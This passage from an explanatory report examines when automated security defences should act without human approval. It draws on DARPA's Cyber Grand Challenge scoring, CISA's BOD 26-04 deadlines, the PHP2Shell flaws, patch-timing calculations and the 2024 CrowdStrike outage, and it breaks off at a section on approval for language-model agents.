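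The playbook could group requests that come from the same rule and call in a second analyst when the number of requests suddenly increases. But the analysts shouldn't dismiss the whole group after finding a few forged alarms, because the real intrusion may be among the rest. If there is independent evidence that a machine is compromised, the software should remove it from the group and handle it separately.

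## What did DARPA's contests show about defense with no human in the loop?

In August 2016, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which no human could approve the computers' actions. Seven computer systems spent most of a day attacking one another's software and defending their own, while the people who had built them sat on couches near the stage. In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) compare watching their system to waiting outside an operating room.

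DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers and a series of unfamiliar programs written for the contest. Each program ran as a network service, and every system had to keep its own copy working. A system could replace its copy with a patched version or filter the traffic to it. It could also attack the six rivals' copies with exploits, which are inputs that take advantage of a flaw. The final had 82 services and 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. DARPA (2016) wanted the machines to find and fix flaws within seconds, and cited estimates that a typical flaw in ordinary software goes unpatched for ten months.

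### How the score worked

A contest that scored only security would have been easy to win, because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. An attacker can't steal anything from a service that ignores every request. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how the organizers designed the scoring to prevent this. For each service in each round, a system earned

100 × availability × security × evaluation

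- Availability ranged from 0 to 1. The organizers ran test cases to see whether the service still worked, and measured how much time, memory and disk space it used. The worse of the two results counted. Using up to 5 percent more time or memory than the original cost nothing, but larger increases lowered the score.
- Security was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round, and 1 if any rival did.
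- Evaluation rewarded attacks. It was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system exploited through that service.

Because the three numbers were multiplied, a service that didn't work earned no points, however secure it was. The most a service could earn in a round was 400 points. A working service that its owner never touched earned 200 if no rival exploited it that round and 100 if one did.

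The 2015 qualifying round was harsher than the final on systems that did nothing. The organizers ran their own exploits against every program, and a system that blocked none of them scored zero for that program. Slow patches also lost points, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recall that one of the teams that crashed the most programs failed to qualify because its patches performed badly. In the final, the organizers ran no exploits of their own, so a system lost no points for a flaw that no rival could exploit.

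### When a patch paid

Installing a patch took the service offline for one round, in which it earned no points. The organizers did this partly to imitate the harm downtime causes in practice, and partly to give rivals a round to look for flaws in the patched version.

Suppose a service has R rounds left, including the round of downtime, and rivals would exploit the unpatched version in X of them. Leaving the service alone earns 200R − 100X points. A perfect patch, which blocks every exploit and doesn't slow the service, earns 200(R − 1). The patch is therefore worthwhile when

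X > 2

A perfect patch raised a system's total score only if it prevented more than two rounds of exploitation. Points from attacks didn't change this threshold as long as the system exploited the same number of rivals each round, because they multiplied the scores with and without the patch by the same factor. This is the earlier comparison between the harm from a mistake and the harm from waiting, with both amounts set by the contest's rules.

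A patch that also makes the service slower has to prevent more. If availability falls to a fraction A, the condition becomes

X > 2R − 2A(R − 1)

A service stayed in the contest for about 17 rounds on average, according to the round-by-round data in *the only winning move* (2016), a blog post analyzing DARPA's records. With 17 rounds left and availability at 95 percent after patching, a patch has to prevent more than 3.6 exploited rounds to raise the score.

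Once a rival has a working exploit, patching is usually the right choice. Suppose the first successful attack comes with ten rounds left, and the rival would repeat it every round. An unpatched service earns 1,000 points over those ten rounds. A system that detects the attack at once and has a patch ready earns 100 in the first round, nothing in the second and 1,600 over the other eight, for a total of 1,700.

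Patching before any attack is much harder to justify. Price and colleagues report that rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 services. The blog post's data imply that they exploited those 20 for about 13 rounds each, or an average of 3.2 rounds across all 82. Perfect patches on every service would have earned about 9,500 points more than doing nothing, but patches that reduced availability by 5 percent would have earned about 3,900 points less. Perfect patches installed only after the first successful attack would have gained about 20,000 points. These estimates assume that early patches were in place before any attack and that a system could recognize an attack immediately.

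### What the top three systems did

The table shows what the top three systems gained by patching. The last three columns come from *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a presentation by Davidson, a member of the team that built Xandra.

| System | Final score | Points lost by defending services that nobody exploited | Points gained by defending exploited services | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
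| Mayhem | 270,042 | 477 | 8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 13,441 | 15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 25,308 | 13,162 | −12,146 |

The other four finalists also lost more points than they gained by defending, with net losses of between 10,429 and 24,690. Only two of the seven systems therefore scored higher than they would have with no defense at all.

Mayhem was the most conservative about patching. According to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), it wrote its own tests for each program, prepared several patches and measured how each affected speed and function. If a patch added more than 5 percent overhead, Mayhem might keep the original, flawed program unless there were signs of an attack on it.

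Alex Rebert, who led the team, described some of those signs to Vamosi on *The Hacker Mind Podcast*. If Mayhem found a flaw within seconds, its rivals would probably find it too, so it was worth patching. A crash was weaker evidence, because a rival that could crash a program might not be able to take control of it. Mayhem patched only ten services, but it would probably have patched more if it hadn't stopped working halfway through the contest.

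Mayhem also tried to provoke its rivals' defenses in the way described in the previous section. When it could crash a program but not exploit it, it sent the crashing input anyway. This was meant to make a rival apply an unnecessary patch and lose a round of points. The tactic carried little risk because the rules didn't penalize failed attacks. Rebert doesn't say whether it worked.

It is less clear how Xandra chose when to patch, but it probably patched most services, and did so well enough to come out slightly ahead. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017) guess instead that it patched a service only when it detected rivals exploiting it. But by Davidson's figures, Xandra lost 13,441 points on the 62 services that nobody exploited, close to the total of about 12,400 it would have lost by patching each of them once. Xandra ranked first for security and second for availability,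 and Davidson reports that a rival got past its defenses on only one service in one round.

Xandra replaced its copy of one service, CROMU_00055, in the same round in which Mayhem, Mechanical Phish and one other system first exploited it, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's official record, *Scores as of this round*. Mechanical Phish replaced its copy one round after Xandra. Mayhem didn't protect its own copy until two rounds after Xandra, even though it already had a working exploit for the service.

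### The cost of patching everything

Mechanical Phish patched nearly every service as soon as it could. If it already had an exploit for a service, it waited one round so the exploit could run against rivals first. If a patch performed badly, it restored the original program and never patched that service again.

The builders chose this rule a few hours before the contest. They assumed that rivals would exploit about 70 percent of the services, because teams had crashed about that share in the qualifying round, but the actual share was 24 percent. At 70 percent, with each exploited service exploited for 13 rounds, the average would have been about nine exploited rounds per service, and patching everything would have been sensible.

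The team also underestimated how often its patches would cause problems. In tests on the qualifying programs, fewer than 2 percent of patches broke a program or slowed it too much, so the team decided not to test for this during the final. In the final, the system produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of them, or 22 percent. A timing error also made it submit several versions of the same patch, each of which took the service offline again. Altogether, the team lost about 17,000 points to downtime.

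The worst stretch began in round 39, when Mechanical Phish patched one service and the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. In response, the software withdrew every patch, which took all those services offline for another round. Between rounds 40 and 42 it earned 3,808 points, while a system that did nothing would have earned 8,700. That difference is almost two-thirds of the gap between Mechanical Phish and second place.

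Price and colleagues describe an unnamed team whose system withdrew good patches because an unrelated service on the same machine was using too much processing time. Each withdrawal followed a reasonable rule, but the rule treated one shared problem as a separate fault in every patched service. A cap on withdrawals per round would have limited the damage, as would a check for a common cause, since several patches that worked a few minutes earlier are unlikely to all go bad at once.

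Team Shellphish later recalculated their score under other strategies. Never patching would have earned 267,065 points and second place. Patching a service only after Mechanical Phish had launched its own exploit against it would have earned 271,506 points and first place, worth another $1.25 million in prize money. That strategy treats the system's successful exploit as evidence that rivals could exploit the service too. The recalculated scores depend on rivals behaving the same way, although some might have launched other exploits against unpatched services.

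A system that connected to the contest and did nothing would have come third, with 255,678 points by Team Shellphish's estimate and 258,500 by the blog post's. Both estimates could be too high, because rivals may have held back exploits that no longer worked on any patched system. The result still shows that these systems could rarely break into unfamiliar software, and that a defender could easily do more harm than the attackers.

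The people who chose the patching rule could not change it during the contest. Rivals were exploiting seven of the 15 active services in round 23, but never more than four from round 25 onward. An operator who saw that decline could have told Mechanical Phish to require more evidence before patching, without approving any individual patch.

### Mayhem stopped working and still won

Mayhem captured almost no flags (the pieces of secret data that prove a successful attack) after round 49. Its builders noticed that it had stopped sending the network traffic it normally sent every round even without a working exploit. They could see the machine was still drawing plenty of power, but they couldn't log in. They asked DARPA to let them restart it. DARPA checked for a fault in its own equipment, found none and refused, because the contest was supposed to test full autonomy.

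Mayhem's builders never found out for certain what went wrong. They think the system received data faster than it could process and fell further behind until it was submitting answers for rounds that had already ended. They had kept few logs because they expected to run it only once. According to *DARPA CGC Recap*, a message on the Dailydave mailing list, some other teams couldn't explain their systems' behavior afterwards either.

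Mayhem won because doing nothing was a good strategy in this contest. It had built a large lead in the first half, and its mostly unpatched services kept running at full speed. In the 46 rounds after round 49, it scored within 300 points of a system that did nothing. By the blog post's figures, that was more than five of its six rivals earned over the same rounds, and about 1,500 points less than Xandra. Mayhem was also lucky that its rivals had few working exploits, and it didn't have to defend against its own attacks, which had been among the strongest.

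On a company's network, containment software that stops working usually has the opposite effect. The machines stay online, as Mayhem's services did, but the intruder keeps access to them. The failure is easy to miss because a SOC that receives no alerts may assume nothing is happening. The software should send a regular signal to a separate monitoring system, which pages someone when the signal stops. A signal that shows only that the machine is switched on isn't enough, since Mayhem was still running. A better test is to give the software a harmless staged alert every hour and check that it responds in time.

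Full autonomy also prevented people from making simple repairs. Mayhem's builders noticed the problem within a few rounds, and a restart might have fixed it, at least for a while. Mechanical Phish analyzed network traffic for only the first 15 rounds, because a bug made it download the entire record every minute. At the last minute, one unnamed team had removed the code that reacted to broken patches, so its system left broken services in place. People could have corrected all of these problems even if they were too slow to approve each action.

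In practice sessions, DARPA let each system connect to the real contest software for about 30 minutes at a time, or roughly five rounds. That was too short to reveal a backlog that takes hours to build up. A company that tests automated containment for only an afternoon could miss the same kind of failure.

### Machines against people, and with them

The day after the final, Mayhem competed against 14 of the best human teams in the world in the capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacking conference. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, had said beforehand that anything but last place would be shocking. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, while the team above it scored 73,368 and the winners scored 113,555. Brumley notes that Mayhem was ahead of some teams on two of the three days.

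Mechanical Phish did better when it played alongside its builders in the same contest. It monitored the people's inputs to each program and used them as starting points for its own search. More than half of the flaws the combined team found came from this search. The people helped it reach parts of a program that it couldn't have reached alone, and it often found the flaw before they did.

Mayhem's builders later won a $45 million Pentagon contract to look for flaws in military software, and Brumley, who heads their company, described the tool as a way to make human experts more productive rather than replace them, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*.

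### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the subject with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to August 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes it as a spiritual successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA organized the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, with help from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final. The organizers are releasing the finalists' systems as open-source software.

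The systems again had to work without human help, this time for up to ten days. They could use language models, and each team had a budget of tens of thousands of dollars per round for computing and model use. The systems examined widely used open-source projects, such as libpng, which many programs use to read images, instead of small programs invented for a contest.

The AI Cyber Challenge tested a different part of defense from the 2016 contest. In 2016, each machine had to decide whether to patch a service that rivals were attacking. In the newer contest, the machines received tasks from the organizers and sent back answers. They didn't attack one another or keep any services running. Because submitting a patch took nothing offline, the contest provides little evidence about when software should act alone on a live network.

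It also left a natural place for human approval. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to accept, so even if a machine writes a patch without help, a person must approve it before it reaches users. Waiting for that review does less harm than it would have in 2016, when a five-minute round could bring six attacks. A maintainer can take a day to read the patch without giving an attacker an advantage if nobody else knows about the flaw, but the same delay can do serious damage if attackers are already using it.

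### What a company could copy

The 2016 contest set exact point penalties for each machine's mistakes. A machine lost 200 points for a round of downtime on a quiet service, whether the service imitated a bank or a game. A company has to estimate how much money it would lose in an hour without its order server, and that amount changes with the time of day.

Even DARPA had trouble measuring the damage that patches did. It kept part of the performance formula secret so that teams couldn't tailor their systems to it, but this also made it hard for teams to judge which patches were worth installing. The measurements also varied by chance. In a service's first round, before anyone could have patched it, average availability differed by 1.6 percentage points between the luckiest and unluckiest teams. Shellphish, the unluckiest team, calculates that swapping the two teams' luck would have changed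 the difference between their scores by 3.2 percent, more than the gap between second and third place. A company that measures its software less carefully should be wary of a rule that automatically reverses an action after a small drop in performance.

The contest also limited the damage an attack could do, which makes the two-round rule unsuitable for a company. An exploited service lost only 100 points per round, unless it was also earning points from attacks. The intruder couldn't use it to steal an administrator's password and take over the other services. On a real network, a company can lose everything to one successful attack, so it should be willing to accept more unnecessary downtime than the contest rewarded.

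The services also ran on an operating system that DARPA had made for the contest, with only seven basic functions and no way to store files. If a patch failed, the machine could therefore restore the original program without losing anyone's data. By contrast, when a company reverses a patch to its order system, the patched version may already have changed the database in a way the old version can't read.

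Walker expected these limits, predicting in the summary of his 2015 talk *Machine vs. Machine* that the first generation of automated systems would not be able to defend working networks. Two years after the final, Tiffany Bao, who studied automated defense at Carnegie Mellon University, described a narrower problem. She told the university that machines could find and patch flaws but had no automatic strategy for deciding whether to do so.

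Companies would benefit most from copying the organizers' test cases. The organizers had programs that could generate thousands of normal requests for each service, along with the correct responses, so a machine could check within minutes whether a patch had broken something. A company could record ordinary requests to its order server and replay them on a test copy after each proposed change. Passing these tests would be a better reason to let the software act alone than a high confidence score from its detector, because the score measures only how likely an attack is, not what the response would break.

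## Should security patches install without change approval?

A security patch alters software that people are using, so most companies put it through change approval, the process that decides whether and when someone may alter a working system. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT departments, distinguishes three kinds of change:

- A standard change is routine and low-risk, and the company has approved the whole class in advance. The monthly Windows update for office laptops is often a standard change.
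- A normal change gets its own review, often from a change advisory board, a group of managers and technical staff that may meet once a week.
- An emergency change needs only a quick yes from one or two senior people, and the board reviews it afterwards.

Standard changes are pre-authorized, while normal changes need approval before they proceed. Deciding whether patches should install without approval therefore mostly means deciding which patches to treat as standard changes.

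The argument is old. O'Reilly's *Maintenance Strategies for Patch Management*, from a handbook for Windows Server 2003, puts patching under formal change control but gives it separate rules, because an attack often follows the announcement of a flaw. In slides from 2005, the security specialist Adam Shostack blames "huge fights" over patching on the way companies judge their staff. The IT department is responsible for uptime and knows that a patch can break things, while the security team is held responsible for break-ins and so wants the patch installed.

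### Where a patch loses 26 days

Suppose a vendor releases a patch for the order server on a Tuesday. The dates below are invented, but the steps are typical.

| Day | What happens | What the patch was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Tuesday | The vendor releases the patch | |
| 2, Thursday | A weekly scan finds that the server needs it | The scan |
| 7, Tuesday | Staff finish testing it on a copy of the server | A free tester |
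| 15, Wednesday | The board approves it | A board meeting, after the request missed the deadline for the one on day 8 |
| 19, Sunday | Staff install it on the standby server | The maintenance window, the agreed time when staff may take systems down |
| 26, Sunday | Staff install it on the main server | A week of normal running on the standby, then the next window |

Staff save a copy of each server before they install the patch. If the server malfunctions in the first hour, they can restore the copy and lose little. Once the server has taken a day of orders, restoring the copy is much harder because it doesn't include those orders.

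The work takes about ten hours: a day of testing, five minutes of the board's time and an hour for each installation. The patch spends the rest of the 26 days waiting. The longest wait is eight days for the board, but abolishing the board would save only seven days because the patch would still have to wait for a Sunday. To finish in three days, the company would also need daily scans, automatic tests and permission to install on any night.

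For *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues analyzed 132 delayed patching tasks over four years in two healthcare organizations and sat in on the meetings of eight teams. Coordination between people was the most common cause of delay, and most delays arose while staff were deploying the patch. Coordination includes getting approval, but also finding an hour when a hospital ward can do without its computers. Because the researchers chose only delayed tasks, their data can't show how often patches are installed on time.

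### A federal deadline of three days

On June 10, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order that federal civilian agencies must obey. It sets a deadline for each flaw according to four yes-or-no questions, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) lists:

- Exposure: can outsiders reach the vulnerable machine from a public network?
- Known exploitation: is the flaw in CISA's catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)?
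- Automation: can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Impact: does the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

The questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each, and the 16 combinations fall into five groups.

| Deadline | Which flaws |
|---|---|
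| 3 days, with a forensic check | In the catalog and giving total control, if the machine is also exposed or the attack can be automated |
| 3 days | Exposed and automatable, and either in the catalog or giving total control, but not both |
| 14 days | In the catalog with at most one other factor; or outside it but exposed, and either automatable or giving total control |
| 60 days | Outside the catalog and only exposed; or outside it, unexposed and automatable |
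| Next scheduled upgrade | Outside the catalog, unexposed and not automatable, even if the flaw gives total control |

When any three factors apply together, agencies have three days to fix the flaw. CISA's previous rule was simpler and allowed more time. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), agencies had 14 days to fix most flaws in the catalog and six months to fix the older ones.

The new rule also lets agencies postpone some patches. One large agency that CISA analyzed would have to fix 1 percent of its flaws within three days and could leave 60 percent until the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects frequent three-day deadlines and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The order takes effect in stages, and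 agencies must follow the deadlines from December 7, 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for the US government.

The forensic check is needed because a patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an attacker who has already exploited it. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, CISA recommends a schedule that starts when a flaw enters the catalog. Within two hours, an agency decides whether it needs the check. Within 24 hours, it collects evidence, especially the contents of memory, and then installs the patch. Analysis follows on the second day and a written report on the third.

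Many patches restart the machine, which erases its memory, so software that automatically patches a server within minutes could destroy the evidence of a break-in. An agency that wants to automate these patches should have the software copy the memory first.

### What the directive leaves open

An agency has to decide which of its machines outsiders can reach, because only the agency knows its own network. CISA publishes the answers to the other three questions for every flaw that has a CVE number, the standard public identifier. FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't, so they don't have to debate the question for each flaw.

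The agency can sometimes extend the deadline by taking the machine off the public internet. If an exposed flaw is automatable and gives total control but isn't in the catalog, this extends the deadline from three days to 60. It doesn't help once the flaw is in the catalog, because a cataloged flaw that is automatable and gives total control must be fixed within three days even if the machine isn't exposed.

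The directive also lets each agency decide whether a person approves each patch. Its deadlines are for completing the repair, and agencies' policies must set out roles and responsibilities, according to Inside Privacy. An agency may keep its change-approval board if the board can act within three days, but one that meets weekly often can't. The realistic choices are to approve these patches in advance or to treat every one as an emergency.

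*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. An agency is supposed to contact CISA if it would have severe difficulty installing a patch, so a person still judges the hardest cases, though not always someone who knows the system.

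### The PHP order of October 2026

Most of the world's websites run on PHP, a programming language. In October 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws in it, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to October 17, four days before the patches came out.

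On October 21, CISA told organizations to patch the PHP flaws at once, although it had not yet seen any exploitation (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). CISA added the flaws to its catalog on the evening of Monday, October 26, and gave civilian agencies until Thursday to patch them. A public web server with these flaws would probably have belonged in the three-day group even before the listing, because it is exposed, the attack gives control of the server, and attackers were already trying it on a large scale.

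The patches came out on a Wednesday. If a change approval board met every Wednesday and had already finished that day's meeting, its next one would have been on October 28, a day before the deadline.

Yet nobody could be sure how urgent the patch was. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, explains that CISA counts failed attempts as "active exploitation" and that there had been thousands of them. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each announced a successful attack and then withdrew the claim. The first real success appears to be one that researchers at the AI company Perplexity had reported by October 27, in which an attacker took control of one of their decoy servers, according to Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*.

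An organization that waited five days for its board would therefore probably have escaped harm, but it could not have known that on October 21. Dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline while they dealt with the flaws, rather than risk an attack. CISA recommended the same to anyone who couldn't patch immediately. A faster patching process would have shortened these outages.

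By October 27, administrators had patched more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services on the internet. A week later, nearly 30 million servers still ran the old software, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, most administrators who were going to patch did so in the first week. Approval delays can't explain all of the unpatched servers, since millions of sites run versions of PHP so old that their owners probably can't update them.

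By then, Kaspersky was also urging administrators to install a second round of patches. A company that treated each round as a separate normal change would have needed its change board's approval twice in two weeks.

### How long organizations take

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, found that exploited flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

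These two results look inconsistent, because a median of 43 days for all flaws would mean that organizations had fixed half of them. The median probably either leaves out flaws that nobody fixed or counts each machine separately. If it leaves out unfixed flaws, the typical wait is much longer than 43 days.

The patching data came from Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Qualys contributed more than a billion records over four editions of the study. Qualys benefits if customers feel they are falling behind, but its records come from organizations that scan for flaws, and those that don't are probably slower to patch. Neither figure shows how many of the days were spent on approval.

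Figures on how fast attackers move are even weaker. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, repeats an estimate from the security company Checkmarx that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days. This median can include only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't measure how likely they are to exploit a particular flaw this week. It also depends on what counts as exploitation. Exploitation of PHP2Shell began four days before the patch if attempts count, but up to six days after it if only successes count.

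Even so, 43 days is far too long for any flaw that attackers use within a week. Cutting the eight-day wait for board approval would help, but most organizations would still patch too late.

### The best day to patch

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) were among the first to calculate how long a company should wait before installing a security patch. A patch installed too early may break something. If the company waits, other people find the patch's faults and the vendor corrects them, but attackers have longer to use the flaw it was meant to fix. From the record of past patches, Beattie and colleagues concluded that the best times to install one were 10 and 30 days after release.

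Shostack, a co-author, wrote on a security mailing list that vendors later replaced about one patch in six, mostly within 30 days. He also suggested that administrators tend to remember the bad patches and forget the rest. Vendors replace some patches because they crash computers and others because they fail to close the hole. Waiting to install the second kind doesn't protect a company, since its old software has the same hole.

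An article on the Linux news site LWN, *When should one apply security patches?*, describes the method as finding the point where the expected cost of a bad patch, which falls over time, crosses the expected cost of a break-in, which rises. That point is easy to explain, but it isn't always the day with the lowest total expected cost.

Suppose a new patch has a 2 percent chance of taking the order server down for six hours. At the earlier cost of $90,000 for such an outage, the expected loss is $1,800. Suppose also that this risk halves every five days as other customers find the faults, and that each day of waiting brings a 0.1 percent chance of a $300,000 attack, an expected loss of $300. The company should patch at once, because the first day of waiting removes only $233 of patch risk while adding $300 of attack risk, and each later day removes even less patch risk. The accumulated attack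 risk equals the remaining patch risk after about three and a half days, but that point doesn't determine when to patch. Waiting is worthwhile only while another day removes more risk than it adds. If the chance of an attack were 0.03 percent a day, the best time to patch would be after about a week.

The 10- and 30-day figures from 2002 are therefore a poor guide today for flaws that attackers exploit quickly. The study's reasoning still applies, and it is why one deadline for every patch makes little sense. Directive 26-04 defers patches for low-risk flaws, where waiting does the least harm.

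### Does a board prevent failures?

A board's approval would justify some delay if it stopped bad changes. The best-known evidence on this comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research program, now part of Google, that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reports its early results. Approval by a manager or board outside the team was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal outside approval lowers the failure rate.

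This is a correlation in what people reported about their own teams. Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards, so a board could prevent some failures and still leave the company with an average failure rate. The surveys also mostly concern software that a team writes itself, where a colleague can read each change. Nobody at the company can read the code in a patch from Microsoft.

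The case for board approval is weaker when the board can't inspect a patch, because it then has to rely on the vendor's description and the company's own test results. If the tests passed, the board has little reason to refuse, and if they failed, the company knows that without a meeting. A board can still notice that two teams plan to restart connected systems on the same night, or that a restart is scheduled during a sale. A shared calendar with blocked dates would prevent most of those conflicts without delaying every patch.

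### The CrowdStrike outage

The strongest argument against letting software update itself is the outage of July 19, 2024. At 04:09 UTC that day, CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running Falcon, its EDR product. The file contained data for detecting attackers who misuse a Windows feature that programs use to communicate with one another. It was not a patch or a new version of Falcon.

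Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one error can crash the whole computer. In its root-cause analysis, published that August, CrowdStrike traced the crash to a new kind of detection rule that had 21 inputs, when Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this kind accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never tried to read it. One of the rules sent on July 19 required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read an input that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

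CrowdStrike's program for checking such files before release was also written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 inputs, so this file passed. The company relied on that check and on the success of earlier files, and did not first run the new file on a working computer. Since the file crashed Windows machines almost everywhere it arrived, a single test machine would very probably have exposed the fault.

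CrowdStrike let customers run the newest version of its Falcon program or either of the previous two, and cautious companies kept important servers a version or two behind. These settings applied only to the program, though many customers thought they had protected themselves against a bad update. CrowdStrike sent detection data to all customers at once so that new detections would reach them quickly.

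CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, less than 1 percent of the world's total. Many could not stay running long enough to receive the correction. Staff often had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, as with McAfee's faulty malware signature in 2010. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find a long recovery key. CrowdStrike reported ten days later that about 99 percent of its Windows customers' machines were back online. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the largest US companies, not counting Microsoft.

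CrowdStrike then made Falcon check how many inputs it has before reading them, and corrected the checking program. It also began releasing detection data in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers control when and where the data installs. Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually and watch for failures. It has also been working with them on security software that runs outside the kernel, where a similar error would stop only the security program.

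As with the faulty malware signatures, a change board would have helped only by delaying CrowdStrike's file. Customers' boards never saw the file because they had approved the whole class of updates when their companies bought Falcon. Any customer whose settings had delayed the file by two hours would have avoided the crash. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1 percent of the 8.5 million machines and watched for crashes, the damage would have been limited to about 85,000 machines.

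### Laptops

Office laptops are the clearest case for automatic installation. In the earlier example, a company with five technicians lost $3 million in work when 1,000 computers broke. If a patch has a 2 percent chance of crashing all 1,000 of that company's laptops, installing it everywhere at once has an expected cost of $60,000.

Suppose the company instead installs the patch on 20 laptops first and on the rest a day later. If the patch is bad, the technicians repair 20 machines in two hours and the company loses about $1,200 of work. The expected cost falls to $24. The other 980 laptops stay unpatched for one more day. The delay is worthwhile unless that day is likely to bring at least one extra $60,000 infection. The 20 laptops should include every common model and department. This test would probably miss a fault that breaks one laptop in 200, but such a fault would break only about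 five of the 1,000.

Once a security patch has run for a day on 20 working laptops, review by a change board adds almost nothing. These patches should be standard changes, and the software should stop the rollout automatically if laptops in the first group crash or stop reporting.

### Servers

A server needs more care because there may be only one or two like it, and an outage affects everyone who uses it. A test on a copy of the server replaces the trial on the first 20 laptops. Suppose the patch again has a 2 percent risk of taking down the order server, and a day of testing catches 80 percent of such faults. Testing then cuts the expected loss from $1,800 to $360, saving $1,440. The test is worth a day's delay if the chance of a $300,000 attack that day is below about 0.5 percent.

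If the board catches a tenth of the remaining faults, a generous assumption given DORA's results, it saves $36. Waiting eight days for the board is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack during the wait is below about 0.012 percent, or one in 8,000, and a flaw with a risk that low could wait for the next upgrade anyway.

During an emergency such as PHP2Shell, testing has to be quick. If the chance of an attack rose to 5 percent a day, each day's delay would cost $15,000, and a test that saves $1,440 would justify waiting only a little over two hours. Automatic tests that replay ordinary orders could finish in that time.

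For most servers, the company should approve in advance any patch that passes the tests, install it on the standby first, and have a rollback ready. The manager who runs the order system should get notice and a few hours to object, since they may know that the accounts department is closing its books that night. If the manager doesn't object, the patch should go ahead.

Erik Nost, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* that most companies do not have fully automatic repair, and that those with automated patching mostly use it on less critical machines. This caution is reasonable where a company has no tests or standby servers. But critical machines are often on the public internet, where patches have the shortest deadlines. A company that automates patching only on less critical machines still has to rush the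 urgent patches through by hand.

### Industrial equipment

Requiring human approval for patches makes the most sense on computers that control machinery. Restarting a controller may mean stopping the production line, and a patch that slightly changes the controller's timing could damage equipment or hurt someone. A plant may have no spare controller to test on, and a staged rollout doesn't help if a failure on the first machine would be dangerous, as it would be on one that runs a boiler. The engineer responsible for the process should approve the patch, rather than a general IT board, just as they should approve isolating such a machine.

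That can mean waiting months for a planned shutdown, and the plant has to make the flaw harder to reach in the meantime. The directive's logic supports this for flaws outside the catalog. If nobody can reach the controller from a public network and attackers can't automate exploitation of the flaw, the patch may wait for the controller's next upgrade. FedRAMP's rules similarly let a cloud provider block the route to a flaw instead of fully fixing it.

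The deadline for fixing a flaw in the catalog is at most 14 days, even on an unexposed machine. A federal agency that can't stop its equipment that soon has to raise the problem with CISA. A private plant can set its own date, but it shouldn't treat isolation from the internet as permanent. Someone may later connect a laptop or a vendor's remote-support link to the controller, so the plant should check regularly that outsiders still can't reach the controller.

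## How are language-model agents in security operations held to approval?

A playbook, a patch or an antivirus signature does what its author wrote, so someone can review it before it runs. A language-model agent uses a language model to plan steps and tools to carry them out, and it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Nobody can review the whole sequence in advance, so a company that connects such an agent to its security tools has to require approval at some other point.

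### From assistants to agents

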